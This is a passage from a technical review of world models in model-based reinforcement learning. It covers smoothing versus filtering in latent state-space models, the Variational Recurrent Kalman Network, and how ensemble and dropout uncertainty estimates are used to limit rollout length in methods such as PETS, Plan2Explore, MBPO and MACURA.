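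$$q(z_t) \propto \exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\ln p(z_t \mid o_{\le T})]\big),$$

where the average runs over the continuations. This is a geometric average of the smoothed beliefs, whereas a correct filter would mix them. Suppose the later images will put the block at 10 cm or at 12 cm with equal odds, each with a spread of 0.1 cm. The correct filtered belief has two peaks. The geometric average has a single peak at 11 cm, also with a spread of 0.1 cm, so it is confidently wrong.

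Bayer and colleagues also proved that the gap vanishes only if later observations carry no further information about the latent state. This roughly holds when the dynamics are deterministic or when each observation shows the full state. They suspect that such cases are overrepresented in research because popular simulators are deterministic, and that this explains why several earlier studies found almost no benefit from smoothing.

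Their own experiments avoided these cases. In one, the model generated handwritten digits row by row, so the same top rows could become a 3, an 8, a 9 or a 0. The bound on the log-probability was $-88.45$ nats per digit with smoothing and $-98.99$ with filtering, and the smoothed model produced the ten digits in much more even proportions. Smoothing also gave better predictions for a drone whose orientation the researchers had removed from the data. On traffic speeds near Seattle, smoothing beat plain filtering, but so did a filter that used the first seven measurements to estimate the starting state.

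The filtered traffic model does not match the hamster example, because its forecasts were too narrow. Training on filtered beliefs can therefore damage a model without making it look more random. *Particle Smoothing Variational Objectives* (2019) supports the general point that filtered beliefs can harm a model. It used a different method and found that dynamics learned from smoothed beliefs predicted observations more accurately than dynamics learned from filtered ones.

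### A test with a known answer

To measure the effect on randomness, Becker and Neumann generated data from a system whose noise they knew. Its four-dimensional state follows a slightly damped oscillation. Each step adds noise with a variance of 0.01, and each observation shows the state with a sensor noise variance of 0.025. The models had to learn the $4 \times 4$ transition matrix and the transition variance from 1,000 sequences of 50 steps, with everything else fixed at its true value.

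With the smoothing bound, the models recovered the true variance of 0.01. With the filtering bound, the learned variance was much larger, and the transition matrix was about ten times further from the true one. The filtered model also estimated the states less accurately, falling short of even a correct filter that uses the same past observations.

For such a simple system, a Kalman smoother computes the optimal smoothed beliefs exactly. Becker and Neumann repeated the smoothing test with a neural network instead of the Kalman smoother and got the same result. The difference therefore comes from the bound, not from the network that computes the posterior.

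For a one-dimensional random walk with the same two variances and everything else fixed at its true value, the transition variance that maximises the filtering bound is about 0.026, or 2.6 times the true value. The estimate is too high because each sampled state inherits part of the sensor's error. When the next observation reveals that error, the model corrects it with a jump, and the transition variance includes these jumps as if they were noise in the environment.

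This is strong evidence about the bound but weaker evidence about Dreamer. The test models had no memory, and because the sensor noise was fixed, the transition model had to absorb much of the mismatch. Becker and Neumann did not measure the transition noise of an RSSM trained on images, where nobody knows the true value in the latent space.

### Accidental regularisation

Becker and Neumann propose that the excess noise helps RSSMs succeed. As an agent improves its policy, it keeps reaching states it has not seen, where an overfitted model would make confident mistakes. Other model-based agents guard against this by estimating epistemic uncertainty. Becker and Neumann argue that the excess noise in an RSSM has a similar effect because it forces the prior to spread its predictions.

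The excess randomness is only a crude substitute for epistemic uncertainty. The figure of 0.026 assumes unlimited data, so more recordings would not reduce it as they would reduce epistemic uncertainty. The argument also gives no reason to expect a larger excess at the unexplored rim of the table than in the middle.

If the hypothesis is right, an RSSM with smoothing should perform worse, and adding an explicit form of epistemic uncertainty should reverse the loss. To add smoothing, Becker and Neumann used a second recurrent network that runs backwards over the encoded images, so that the posterior at each step also receives information from later images. For epistemic uncertainty, they used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network so that its predictions vary. They tested each version in both PlaNet and Dreamer.

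The table gives plain averages of the final scores per task, out of a maximum of 1,000. The last two rows are for the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network (VRKN), a proposed replacement for the RSSM.

| Model | PlaNet, 6 tasks | Dreamer, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RSSM | 772 | 695 |
| RSSM with dropout | 775 | 692 |
| RSSM with smoothing | 574 | 578 |
| RSSM with smoothing and dropout | 583 | 603 |
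| VRKN without dropout | 701 | 524 |
| VRKN | 762 | 715 |

Smoothing made the RSSM clearly worse, as predicted, but dropout did not fix it. Becker and Neumann blame the backward network, which adds complexity and, in their view, is poorly suited to the task.

The lower scores may have a simpler explanation. During training, the backward network summarises all the later images. When the agent acts, there are none, so the network receives only the current image and an empty memory. The posterior then receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, which alone could lower the scores. The experiment therefore can't show that the RSSM got worse because it lost its excess noise.

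Becker and Neumann enlarged the state of PlaNet's memoryless model from 30 numbers to 230, the size of the full RSSM's state. Neither this nor dropout helped significantly, which suggests that the model's smaller size wasn't the only reason it did worse than the full RSSM. The results are consistent with their view that excess noise destabilises a purely random state, but don't prove it.

### The Variational Recurrent Kalman Network

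The VRKN is designed so that smoothing needs no extra network. Its latent state has 230 numbers, all of them random, and no deterministic memory. The belief about each number is a bell curve with a mean and a variance. At every step of a recording, the model does the following:

1. **Encode.** A network turns the image into a vector $w_t$, which serves as a noisy measurement of the latent state, and a variance $\sigma^w_t$ for each entry. If something hides the block, the network can assign a large variance to the entries that describe it.
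2. **Update.** A Kalman update combines the prior belief (mean $\mu^-_t$, variance $P^-_t$) with the measurement. For each entry,
$$k_t = \frac{P^-_t}{P^-_t + \sigma^w_t}, \qquad \mu^+_t = \mu^-_t + k_t (w_t - \mu^-_t), \qquad P^+_t = (1 - k_t) P^-_t .$$
The gain $k_t$ is close to 1 for a precise measurement and close to 0 for a useless one.
3. **Predict.** Another network takes the updated mean and the action and outputs a factor $A_t$, an offset $b_t$ and a transition variance $\sigma^{\text{dyn}}_t$ for each entry. The next prior belief is
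$$\mu^-_{t+1} = A_t \mu^+_t + b_t, \qquad P^-_{t+1} = A_t^2 P^+_t + \sigma^{\text{dyn}}_t .$$
The dynamics are linear around the current estimate but can differ at every step. $A_t$ stays between 0.1 and 0.99, so old errors fade.
4. **Smooth.** After the last step, a backward pass revises every belief, with the superscript $s$ for smoothed values:
$$\mu^s_t = \mu^+_t + C_t (\mu^s_{t+1} - \mu^-_{t+1}), \qquad C_t = \frac{A_t P^+_t}{P^-_{t+1}} .$$
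5. **Train.** The model draws latent states from the smoothed beliefs, reconstructs images and rewards from them, and maximises the smoothing bound.

Dropout in the prediction network represents uncertainty about the dynamics. Smoothing has no weights of its own, so the smoothed beliefs can be good only if the filtered ones are. The agent can therefore skip the backward pass when it acts and use the filtered beliefs, which avoids the mismatch in the smoothed RSSM. *Linear Variational State-Space Filtering* (2022) presents another way to train with the smoothing posterior and still get a filter for real-time use.

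Suppose the first belief in the blurred-image example has a mean of 10 cm and a variance of 1 cm². Nobody touches the block, so $A_t = 1$ and $b_t = 0$, and the transition variance is 0.01 cm². The sharp image then shows the block at 12 cm, also with a variance of 0.01 cm². The gain is $1.01/1.02 \approx 0.99$, which moves the second belief to 11.98 cm. The backward pass then moves the first belief to 11.96 cm. The transition model now has to fit a movement of 0.02 cm between the two steps. Without smoothing, the movement would be 1.98 cm, about 20 standard deviations of the transition noise.

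On the standard tasks the VRKN matched the RSSM, and with Dreamer it tended to need less experience to reach the same score. Without dropout it fell behind, especially with Dreamer (524 against 715). This is the best support for the regularisation hypothesis, because smoothing alone did not match the RSSM but smoothing with dropout did. However, dropout also reduces ordinary overfitting, so the result does not show that modelling epistemic uncertainty caused the improvement, or that the RSSM gets the same benefit from its excess noise.

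### Hidden objects, missing frames and two sensors

The standard tasks are almost deterministic, so they hardly test whether a model estimates randomness correctly. Becker and Neumann changed four of them to make the environment noisier and less visible, and compared Dreamer agents using each of the two models. In all the occlusion tests and half of the others, they added random noise to the actions before the simulator carried them out.

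- In the occlusion tests, discs drifted across the image or walls slid over it. Only the visible pixels counted towards the reconstruction loss, which requires knowing which pixels are hidden. Becker and Neumann admit that this is unrealistic.
- In the missing-frame tests, the model received one image every 4 to 8 steps.
- In the sensor tests, it also received some of the robot's own positions at every step. In the task of catching a ball in a cup, for instance, it knew where the cup was but had to find the ball in the occasional images.

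These are again plain averages over the four tasks:

| Test | VRKN | RSSM |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting discs, noisy actions | 557 | 510 |
| Sliding walls, noisy actions | 752 | 685 |
| Missing frames | 543 | 397 |
| Missing frames, noisy actions | 497 | 295 |
| Two sensors | 738 | 637 |
| Two sensors, noisy actions | 653 | 487 |

The VRKN's lead was large for missing frames and modest for occlusions, where the RSSM scored slightly higher on one task with discs. If the belief drifts 0.6 cm from the truth during a gap of six steps, smoothing can spread the correction over all six transitions at 0.1 cm each, so the squared changes add up to 0.06. An RSSM has to make the whole correction when the next image arrives, which gives a squared change of 0.36, and training then raises the RSSM's estimate of the noise.

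The VRKN's lead over the RSSM did not come from its ability to skip the Kalman update when an image is missing, which the RSSM cannot do. A VRKN that instead received a placeholder image and a flag, like the RSSM, did at least as well on average as the version that skips the update (581 without noisy actions and 536 with them).

The reconstructed images contain a more direct sign of overstated randomness. In one recording of the ball and cup, discs covered both objects from the start. While the objects stayed hidden, the VRKN's reconstruction barely changed, whereas the RSSM's showed them moving without any visual evidence. This is only one example, but excess transition noise would look like this. The VRKN differs from the RSSM in its dynamics and lack of deterministic memory as well as its training bound, so smoothing may not explain the whole gap in scores.

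### Rival explanations and later tests

*Evaluating and Improving Recurrent Kalman Networks*, a summary of the same project on the website of the German high-performance computing network HKHLR, suggests instead that the noise from sampling helps the RSSM by improving exploration. Regularisation and exploration are hard to tell apart while the agent collects its own data, but training on a fixed set of recordings would separate them because it involves no exploration. The summary also names the choice of dropout as a key limitation and says that open questions remain about how RSSMs work in practice.

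*KalMamba* (Becker, Freymuth and Neumann, 2024) tested the models again on four control tasks, this time with a policy that learned directly from the estimated states, without imagined rollouts. On ordinary images, the RSSM and the VRKN both matched or beat DreamerV3. When the models instead received measured states, with noise on both the measurements and the actions, the VRKN clearly outperformed the RSSM, which did better than a policy with no world model. Better state estimates therefore help even without imagined rollouts. The experiment was small, with four runs per task, and came from the same research group.

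It also measured how long training with smoothing takes. The VRKN has to process a recording step by step, as the RSSM does. With 256-step sequences, it completed only 650,000 of the planned million environment steps in 24 hours, and both models scored lower on long sequences than on short ones. KalMamba keeps the Kalman filter and smoother but computes all steps of a sequence in parallel, using a fast sequence network called Mamba to produce the dynamics. Its training time hardly grew with sequence length. It almost matched the VRKN on the noisy tasks and was slightly worse than the other models on images. Removing dropout lowered its scores, which agrees with the VRKN results.

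*Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) applies a related idea to an already trained world model. It uses new observations to correct the predicted latent states while the robot works, without changing the model's weights. On three out-of-distribution tasks, a Kalman filter with an estimated gain reduced the uncorrected model's latent error, and the new method reduced it by a further 8 to 22%. An RSSM trained on the same limited data gained less from observations, since its posterior had only 3 to 8% less error than its prior.

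RSSM training has changed little. *ELVIS* (2026) still uses the filtering posterior and describes the random latent as capturing aleatoric uncertainty, and Berger and colleagues use the same posterior in their study of epistemic uncertainty. Becker's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic World and Behavior Models for Embodied Agents* (2025), repeats the criticism that world models of this kind often fail to represent the different sources of uncertainty properly.

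## Measuring what a model does not know

A single RSSM gives one prediction for every push, whether or not its training data contained anything similar. Comparing the predictions of several models that all fit the same recordings gives more information. Suppose five separately trained networks predict how far a push will move the block. Their means are 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9 cm, and each network also outputs a variance of 0.04 cm². The variances describe randomness in the push, while the differences between the means reflect uncertainty about which weights are right.

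### Variance and entropy

The split of variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts is known as the law of total variance. For an ensemble of $K$ members with means $\mu_k$ and variances $\sigma_k^2$, it becomes

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. In the example, the first term is 0.04. The means average 1.0 and differ from it by 0, 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, so the second term is $0.10/5 = 0.02$. The total is 0.06 cm², a standard deviation of about 0.24 cm.

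Variance suits a distance, but it fits poorly when the outcome is a category, as in DreamerV2's latents. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, give the same split for entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. Entropy is 0 for a certain outcome and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats for a fair coin. For an outcome $y$ and weights $\theta$,

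$$\underbrace{H[y]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[y \mid \theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights. For a ball dropped on a ridge, five members might give these probabilities that it falls left:

| Ridge | Members' probabilities of "left" | Total entropy | Average entropy of the members | Mutual information |
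|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| New | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The average prediction is 50% on both ridges, and only the last two columns separate a known coin flip from a guess.

Mutual information also measures how much observing an outcome would reduce uncertainty about the weights, on average, so it can guide data collection. Depeweg and colleagues tested this on three small problems, adding a batch of data in each of 150 rounds. On a simulated system with complicated noise, choosing inputs by mutual information gave a test log-likelihood of 1.18, against 0.57 for choosing by total entropy. On a problem where the two measures behaved alike, choosing between them made almost no difference. In the simulated system, epistemic uncertainty did not depend only on the amount of nearby data. It was highest at an edge where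 the dynamics abruptly send the agent back to the start, although data were scarcer elsewhere.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proves that the two splits are the same identity applied to different losses, squared error and log-probability. They can still give different results for the same prediction. Suppose one member predicts that the ball lands at −1 or +1 with equal odds and another predicts that it always stops at 0. Both means are 0, so the variance of the means is 0, but the mutual information is 0.69 nats because a single drop would show which member is right. According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), the two measures roughly match only when each member's prediction is close to a bell curve of constant width.

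### Ensembles and dropout

Both formulas average over the distribution of weights that remain plausible given the data. Calculating it exactly requires too much computation for a large neural network, so researchers approximate it with a few samples.

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train five networks from different random starting weights, each on the same data in a different order. Every network outputs a mean and a variance, and is trained to maximise the probability of the recorded outcomes. This training objective heavily penalises too small a variance when the prediction is wrong, and applies a smaller penalty to too large a variance on every prediction. The final prediction is the equal-weight mixture of the five, whose variance is the total in the formula above.

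An older way to make ensemble members differ is to train each on a bootstrap sample, drawn from the data with replacement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that different starting weights produced enough variety on their own, and that bootstrapping made predictions worse because each network then sees only about 63% of the distinct data points.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Becker and Neumann used in the VRKN, needs only one network. Dropout normally runs only during training, to reduce overfitting, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, also leave it on during prediction and run each input through the network many times. The spread of the outputs estimates the epistemic variance, to which they add a constant for the noise in the data. They show that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximate distribution over the weights. When trained on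 about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, an ordinary network confidently predicted a nonsensical value for a point far beyond the data. With dropout left on, the predictions there were still nonsensical, but they varied widely.

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) point out in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* that the spread from dropout need not shrink as data accumulate. For example, a network might have a single weight whose best value is 1 and an input of 1, which dropout removes 10% of the time. With the weight at its best value, the output is 1 in 90% of passes and 0 in the rest, so the variance is 0.09 whether the network was trained on ten examples or ten million. Ensembles do better in principle because their members can converge, but Charpentier and colleagues know of no guarantee that they will, or that five members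 will disagree at inputs far from the data.

### Trajectory sampling in PETS

PETS was the first widely used planner to carry both kinds of uncertainty through a rollout. Chua and colleagues train five networks on bootstrap samples. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the change in the measured state. To score an action sequence, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each to one of the networks. At every step, the assigned network predicts a distribution and the particle moves to a random draw from it. The score is the average return over the particles, and the cross-entropy method searches for the sequence with the highest score.

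Chua and colleagues tried two versions: in TS1, each particle switches to a randomly chosen member at every step, and in TS∞, it keeps the same member for the whole rollout. The two can predict very different variances. Suppose the robot repeats the example push ten times, and each member predicts the same mean and variance every time. In both versions, the members' own noise adds $10 \times 0.04 = 0.4$ to the variance of the final position. If particles keep their members, a member that is 0.2 cm too high on one push is 2 cm too high after ten, so disagreement adds $100 \times 0.02 = 2.0$. If particles switch, high and low errors largely cancel, and disagreement adds only $10 \times 0.02 = 0.2$.

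The plan succeeds if the block ends within 1 cm of the expected 10 cm. About 40% of particles succeed when each keeps the same ensemble member throughout, and about 80% succeed when they switch members between pushes. The lower figure is the better estimate here because the table's friction doesn't change between pushes, so the same member is nearest the truth on every push.

Keeping each particle with the same ensemble member throughout a rollout also lets the planner separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The average variance among particles of the same member is aleatoric, and the variance among the members' average positions is epistemic. PETS does not use this separation; it maximises the average return and neither avoids nor seeks disagreement among members.

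In the 2018 tests on four simulated tasks, a full probabilistic ensemble did best on every task except the simplest, balancing a pole on a cart. Next came a single probabilistic network, then an ensemble of deterministic networks, then a single deterministic network. On a simulated running robot, PETS needed about an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic, a strong method without a world model. How the planner propagated uncertainty mattered much less than the type of network. One possible reason is that PETS replans at every step, so an error in the predicted spread ten steps ahead seldom changes the next action.

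Training does not control the aleatoric variance that a network outputs for unfamiliar inputs, and in their tests Chua and colleagues saw it collapse to zero or explode. They fixed this by limiting the variance to the range seen on the training data. Without the limit, a push along the untried rim could look perfectly predictable.

PETS set the pattern for later agents that plan with measured states, and most of them still use probabilistic ensembles. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaced the ensemble with dropout, kept trajectory sampling, and reached an average return of about 40 on a simulated robot-arm task where PETS reached about 20. Sampling over ensemble members makes rollouts more random than the environment. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) correct this with a method called Infoprop in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement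 Learning*.

### Disagreement in a latent space

Training five complete RSSMs would multiply the cost of the image encoder and decoder by five. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, train one RSSM and add five small networks beside it. Each takes the latent state and an action and predicts the embedding of the next image, which is the vector that the encoder computes from it. The five learn by squared error, so they output means only. Their agent, Plan2Explore, computes the disagreement

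$$D = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k} (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2$$

for each entry of the embedding. Dividing by $K-1$ instead of $K$ would turn the 0.02 in the example into 0.025, which makes no difference when the agent compares actions.

Plan2Explore uses the disagreement as a reward for exploring:

1. Train the RSSM and the five predictors on all recordings so far.
2. Train a policy inside the RSSM's imagined rollouts to reach states where the predictors will disagree.
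3. Run that policy in the environment, add the new recordings and return to step 1.

The policy can seek out unfamiliar situations before visiting them. Earlier curiosity methods mostly rewarded an agent for surprises that had already happened and so were no longer new.

Sekar and colleagues derive the reward from mutual information. Because the predictors' variance is fixed, their average entropy is the same for every action, so the mutual information is largest where the total entropy is largest, which is where the five predictors' means are far apart. The total entropy has no convenient formula, so they use the variance of the means instead.

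The fixed variance makes the measure robust to noise. After enough drops on the ridge, all five networks predict the same average landing spot, the reward vanishes, and the agent moves on. An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep dropping the ball. However, the networks can agree on the average long before anyone knows the odds or the shape of the distribution.

On 20 control tasks, Plan2Explore explored without reward for up to a million steps, then received the reward function and trained a policy purely in imagination. It performed nearly as well as Dreamer, which received rewards throughout, and better than other exploration methods. This shows that disagreement leads an agent to useful data. It is weaker evidence that the size of the disagreement matches the size of the model's error, because exploration can work without that match.

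Berger and colleagues use a variant in which five predictors of the RSSM's next memory each output a Gaussian distribution. They compare whole distributions, so two predictors with equal means but different variances count as disagreeing. They also test how such disagreement scores behave over long rollouts, where the single RSSM generates every state and the predictors are used only to score it.

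### What agreement can hide

Disagreement is the part of the members' error that they do not share. If the true average movement is $\mu^*$, their average squared error is exactly

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k - \mu^*)^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{(\bar\mu - \mu^*)^2}_{\text{shared error}} .$$

Suppose the block really moves 1.5 cm on average. The members' average squared error is 0.27, of which disagreement accounts for 0.02 and shared error for the other 0.25. Some of them must be wrong when disagreement is high, but low disagreement doesn't show that the members are accurate unless there is reason to think the shared error is small. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* adds a term for this shared error, called "grounding", to the usual two. Calculating it requires the true distribution, which a planner doesn't have.

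Ensemble members can share errors because they share training data. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) divides epistemic variance into a part due to the particular data and a part due to chance in training, such as the starting weights. Five networks trained on the same recordings differ only because of chance in training. If the robot had made different recordings, the predictions of all five might have shifted together. Bootstrap samples only partly reproduce this variation, since they contain no push that the robot never made. Ensemble disagreement also misses systematic faults in the recordings. Every member trained on the wrongly scaled positions in DINO-WM's Wall data would learn the same wrong step size, which may be why penalising disagreement there helped less than checking the actions against the predicted movement.

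The encoder is another source of error that the predictors share. All five predictors in Plan2Explore receive the same latent state and are trained to predict embeddings from the same encoder. If the encoder was never trained on images of the table's rim and maps a block touching it to the vector for a block in the open, the predictors receive a familiar input and agree. If the encoder leaves out a one-pixel ball, their disagreement cannot reflect uncertainty about where the ball goes. The amount of disagreement also depends on the scale of the embedding, since halving every number in it cuts the disagreement to a quarter without changing what the model has learned.

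The ensemble members may also all have the wrong form. Five bell curves fitted to the ridge will agree on one wide bump in the middle, and more data will only bring them closer together. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that Bayesian averaging over weights assumes that one of the candidate models is true, and that even exact averaging may be unreliable when the inputs shift. Berger and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of accuracy only if the networks are large enough to represent the dynamics.

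### Whether the two kinds can be separated

The formulas always produce two numbers, but several researchers dispute that these correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that aleatoric scores detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic scores did, and that epistemic scores predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones did. The two are linked even in a simple linear model. If an average is estimated from $n$ pushes with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so noisier pushes also make the average more uncertain.

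Mutual information has the defect of depending on the ensemble members' probabilities themselves as well as the gap between them. Two members that give probabilities of 45% and 55% have a mutual information of 0.005 nats, while members that give 0% and 10% have 0.036, although the gap is the same. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites this dependence as a reason to use variances. It also cites work in which existing estimators performed almost at random once the data contained real ambiguity.

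In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover everything researchers want to know: how uncertain a model is, how much more data would help, how accurate it is and how scattered the outcomes are. The formula for mutual information does not include new data, so calling mutual information "reducible" is an extra claim. They propose directly calculating how much the uncertainty would fall if particular data arrived.

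Some data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but the agent may not be collecting that data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case with no randomness in which the members' uncertainty stays at $\ln 2$ nats no matter how much of the usual data is added, while a single observation of another kind removes it. Something similar happens on the block-pushing table if the robot only pushes in the middle. Ten thousand more pushes there will not show whether the rim stops the block or bounces it back, but one push against the rim will.

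Defenders of the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty reply that it is clear once the model and its inputs are fixed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random to most observers but largely predictable to one who knows the coin's exact physical state. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds that "aleatoric" covers both noise that a richer model could explain and noise that the underlying theory makes irreducible. A planner can treat both kinds of noise alike because it has to act with the model it has.

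Some evidence suggests that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be estimated separately in practice. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) computes them with separate parts of a classifier. The epistemic estimate tracked the classifier's mistakes and the aleatoric estimate tracked disagreement among human labellers, but only on datasets that recorded that disagreement. Robot recordings rarely contain a comparable record of variation, since each push happens once. Depeweg and colleagues cleanly separated the two uncertainties on problems with known noise, but only with approximations of the weight distribution that closely matched a much slower reference method.

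In a latent world model, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the encoder. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives an example of two classes that overlap when a classifier sees only one feature. Adding a second feature separates the classes, which lowers aleatoric uncertainty, but it also spreads the same data over a larger space with more empty regions, which raises epistemic uncertainty. A more detailed encoder could have the same effect in a world model. Disagreement might then rise even as predictions improve, so a threshold chosen for one encoder does not carry over to another.

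## Using uncertainty to decide how far to trust a rollout

An estimate of a model's epistemic uncertainty helps only if it changes what the agent does. Most methods use it to stop a rollout early or to give uncertain predictions less weight. They build on the simpler rule of keeping every rollout short, which needs no such estimate.

### Short rollouts from real states

Five-step rollouts that all start at the beginning of a 200-step task would never reach its later stages. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, start them instead from states recorded anywhere along the agent's past paths, so that many short rollouts together cover the whole task. Their method, Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), is a form of background planning with measured states:

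1. Train an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks on all recorded transitions.
2. Let the current policy take a step in the environment and record it.
3. Pick 400 recorded states at random. From each, run the policy in the model for $k$ steps, with a randomly chosen network making each prediction.
4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the imagined transitions, using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). SAC trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates returns.
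5. Go back to step 2, and retrain the ensemble from time to time.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes practical methods that mix real transitions with imagined ones to limit the effect of model errors, often using 5 to 20 imagined transitions for each real one.

On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 environment steps as SAC alone did after 3 million. Giving SAC as many updates per step without a model sped it up only slightly, so most of the speedup came from the imagined data. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule raised the rollout length $k$ from 1 to 15 during training, but a fixed $k$ of 1 kept much of the benefit. The Hopper model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies trained on them did worse than those trained on short rollouts. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

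Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation. On Hopper, the policy's returns in the model and in the environment were highly correlated, and across tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. A search that picks the best of many noisy estimates overestimates the return instead. Short rollouts probably give the policy little chance to reach states where the model is badly wrong.

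### Why the bound favours no model at all

Janner and colleagues also asked how long the rollouts should be in theory. Let $\varepsilon_m$ be the model's one-step error on the states visited by the policy that collected the data, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ the largest difference between that policy and the new one, both as total variation distances. If $\eta$ is the new policy's real return, $\eta^{\text{branch}}$ its return with branched rollouts, and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward, then

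$$\eta \ge \eta^{\text{branch}} - 2 r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{(\gamma^k + 2)\,\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k\,(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

An agent that improves its return in the model by more than the subtracted amount is certain to improve in the real environment. The first two terms in the bracket shrink as $k$ grows, because longer rollouts depend more on the new policy and less on the old one. The last term grows because every step adds model error.

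Extending the rollout from $k$ to $k+1$ steps lowers the first two terms by $\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ in total and raises the last by $(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)/(1-\gamma)$. The increase is at least twice the decrease, even if $\varepsilon_m$ is zero, so the bound is best at $k = 0$, which means not using the model.

The cause is the term $2\varepsilon_\pi$. The proof assumes nothing about how well the model generalises, so the bound must allow for large errors wherever the new policy differs from the old one. Janner and colleagues measured these errors in practice by training a model on one policy's data, improving the policy without retraining the model, and testing the model under each new policy. The error grew as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

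With the model's error under the new policy, $\varepsilon_{m'}$, in place of the worst case, the bracket becomes

$$\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma},$$

and an extra step now pays as long as $\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_{m'}$. Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$. A model error of 0.1 justifies no rollout, an error of 0.09 justifies 11 steps, and an error of 0.05 justifies 69.

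This makes short rollouts plausible but doesn't determine how long they should be. The measurements used the model's training loss and the KL divergence between policies, which are only proxies for the distances in the theorem. The experiments used rollout lengths chosen separately for each task.

### Stopping where the ensemble disagrees

MBPO uses the same rollout length $k$ in the middle of the table as next to the untried rim. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) introduces MACURA, which keeps MBPO's overall design but varies the length by location, based on how much the ensemble members disagree at each step.

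The check compares the members' predictions in pairs, using a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence that has a simple formula for bell curves. For two members with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and means a distance $d$ apart, it equals $d^2/(8\sigma^2)$. For the five networks that predict a push of 0.8 to 1.2 cm, each with a variance of 0.04 cm², the average over all pairs is 0.16. If the variances were ten times larger, the average would be 0.016, so the same disagreement gives a smaller divergence where the outcome is noisy.

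MACURA ends a rollout when the model's uncertainty reaches a threshold, and discards the step that reached it. To set the threshold, it takes the 95th percentile of the uncertainty over the first steps of all rollouts, averages this over every round so far and multiplies it by a constant $\xi$. First steps start from recorded states, so with $\xi = 1$ the uncertainty exceeds the threshold in only about 5% of familiar states.

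No rollout may exceed 10 steps, because small errors still add up where the ensemble agrees. If the one-step error in the trusted region is at most $\Delta p$, the gap between imagined and real return over steps 0 to $T$ is at most

$$2 r_{\max} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t (t+1)\, \Delta p .$$

With $\Delta p = 0.01$, $r_{\max} = 1$ and no discount, this is 1.3 for $T = 10$ and 103 for $T = 100$. The second value is more than the total reward available in 100 steps.

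MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO, especially on Ant and on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, and it often outperformed SAC by the end of training. Some of its lead over MBPO came from exploration, because MACURA, unlike MBPO, added random variation to its actions in the environment. Removing this variation substantially lowered MACURA's performance on Humanoid. Learning also became unstable when the researchers fixed MACURA's threshold in advance instead of adapting it.

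A large $\xi$ led to model exploitation, as expected. A small $\xi$ unexpectedly made learning unstable too. The researchers suspect that very strict stopping leaves a narrow set of imagined data, and the critic overfits to it.

### Infoprop

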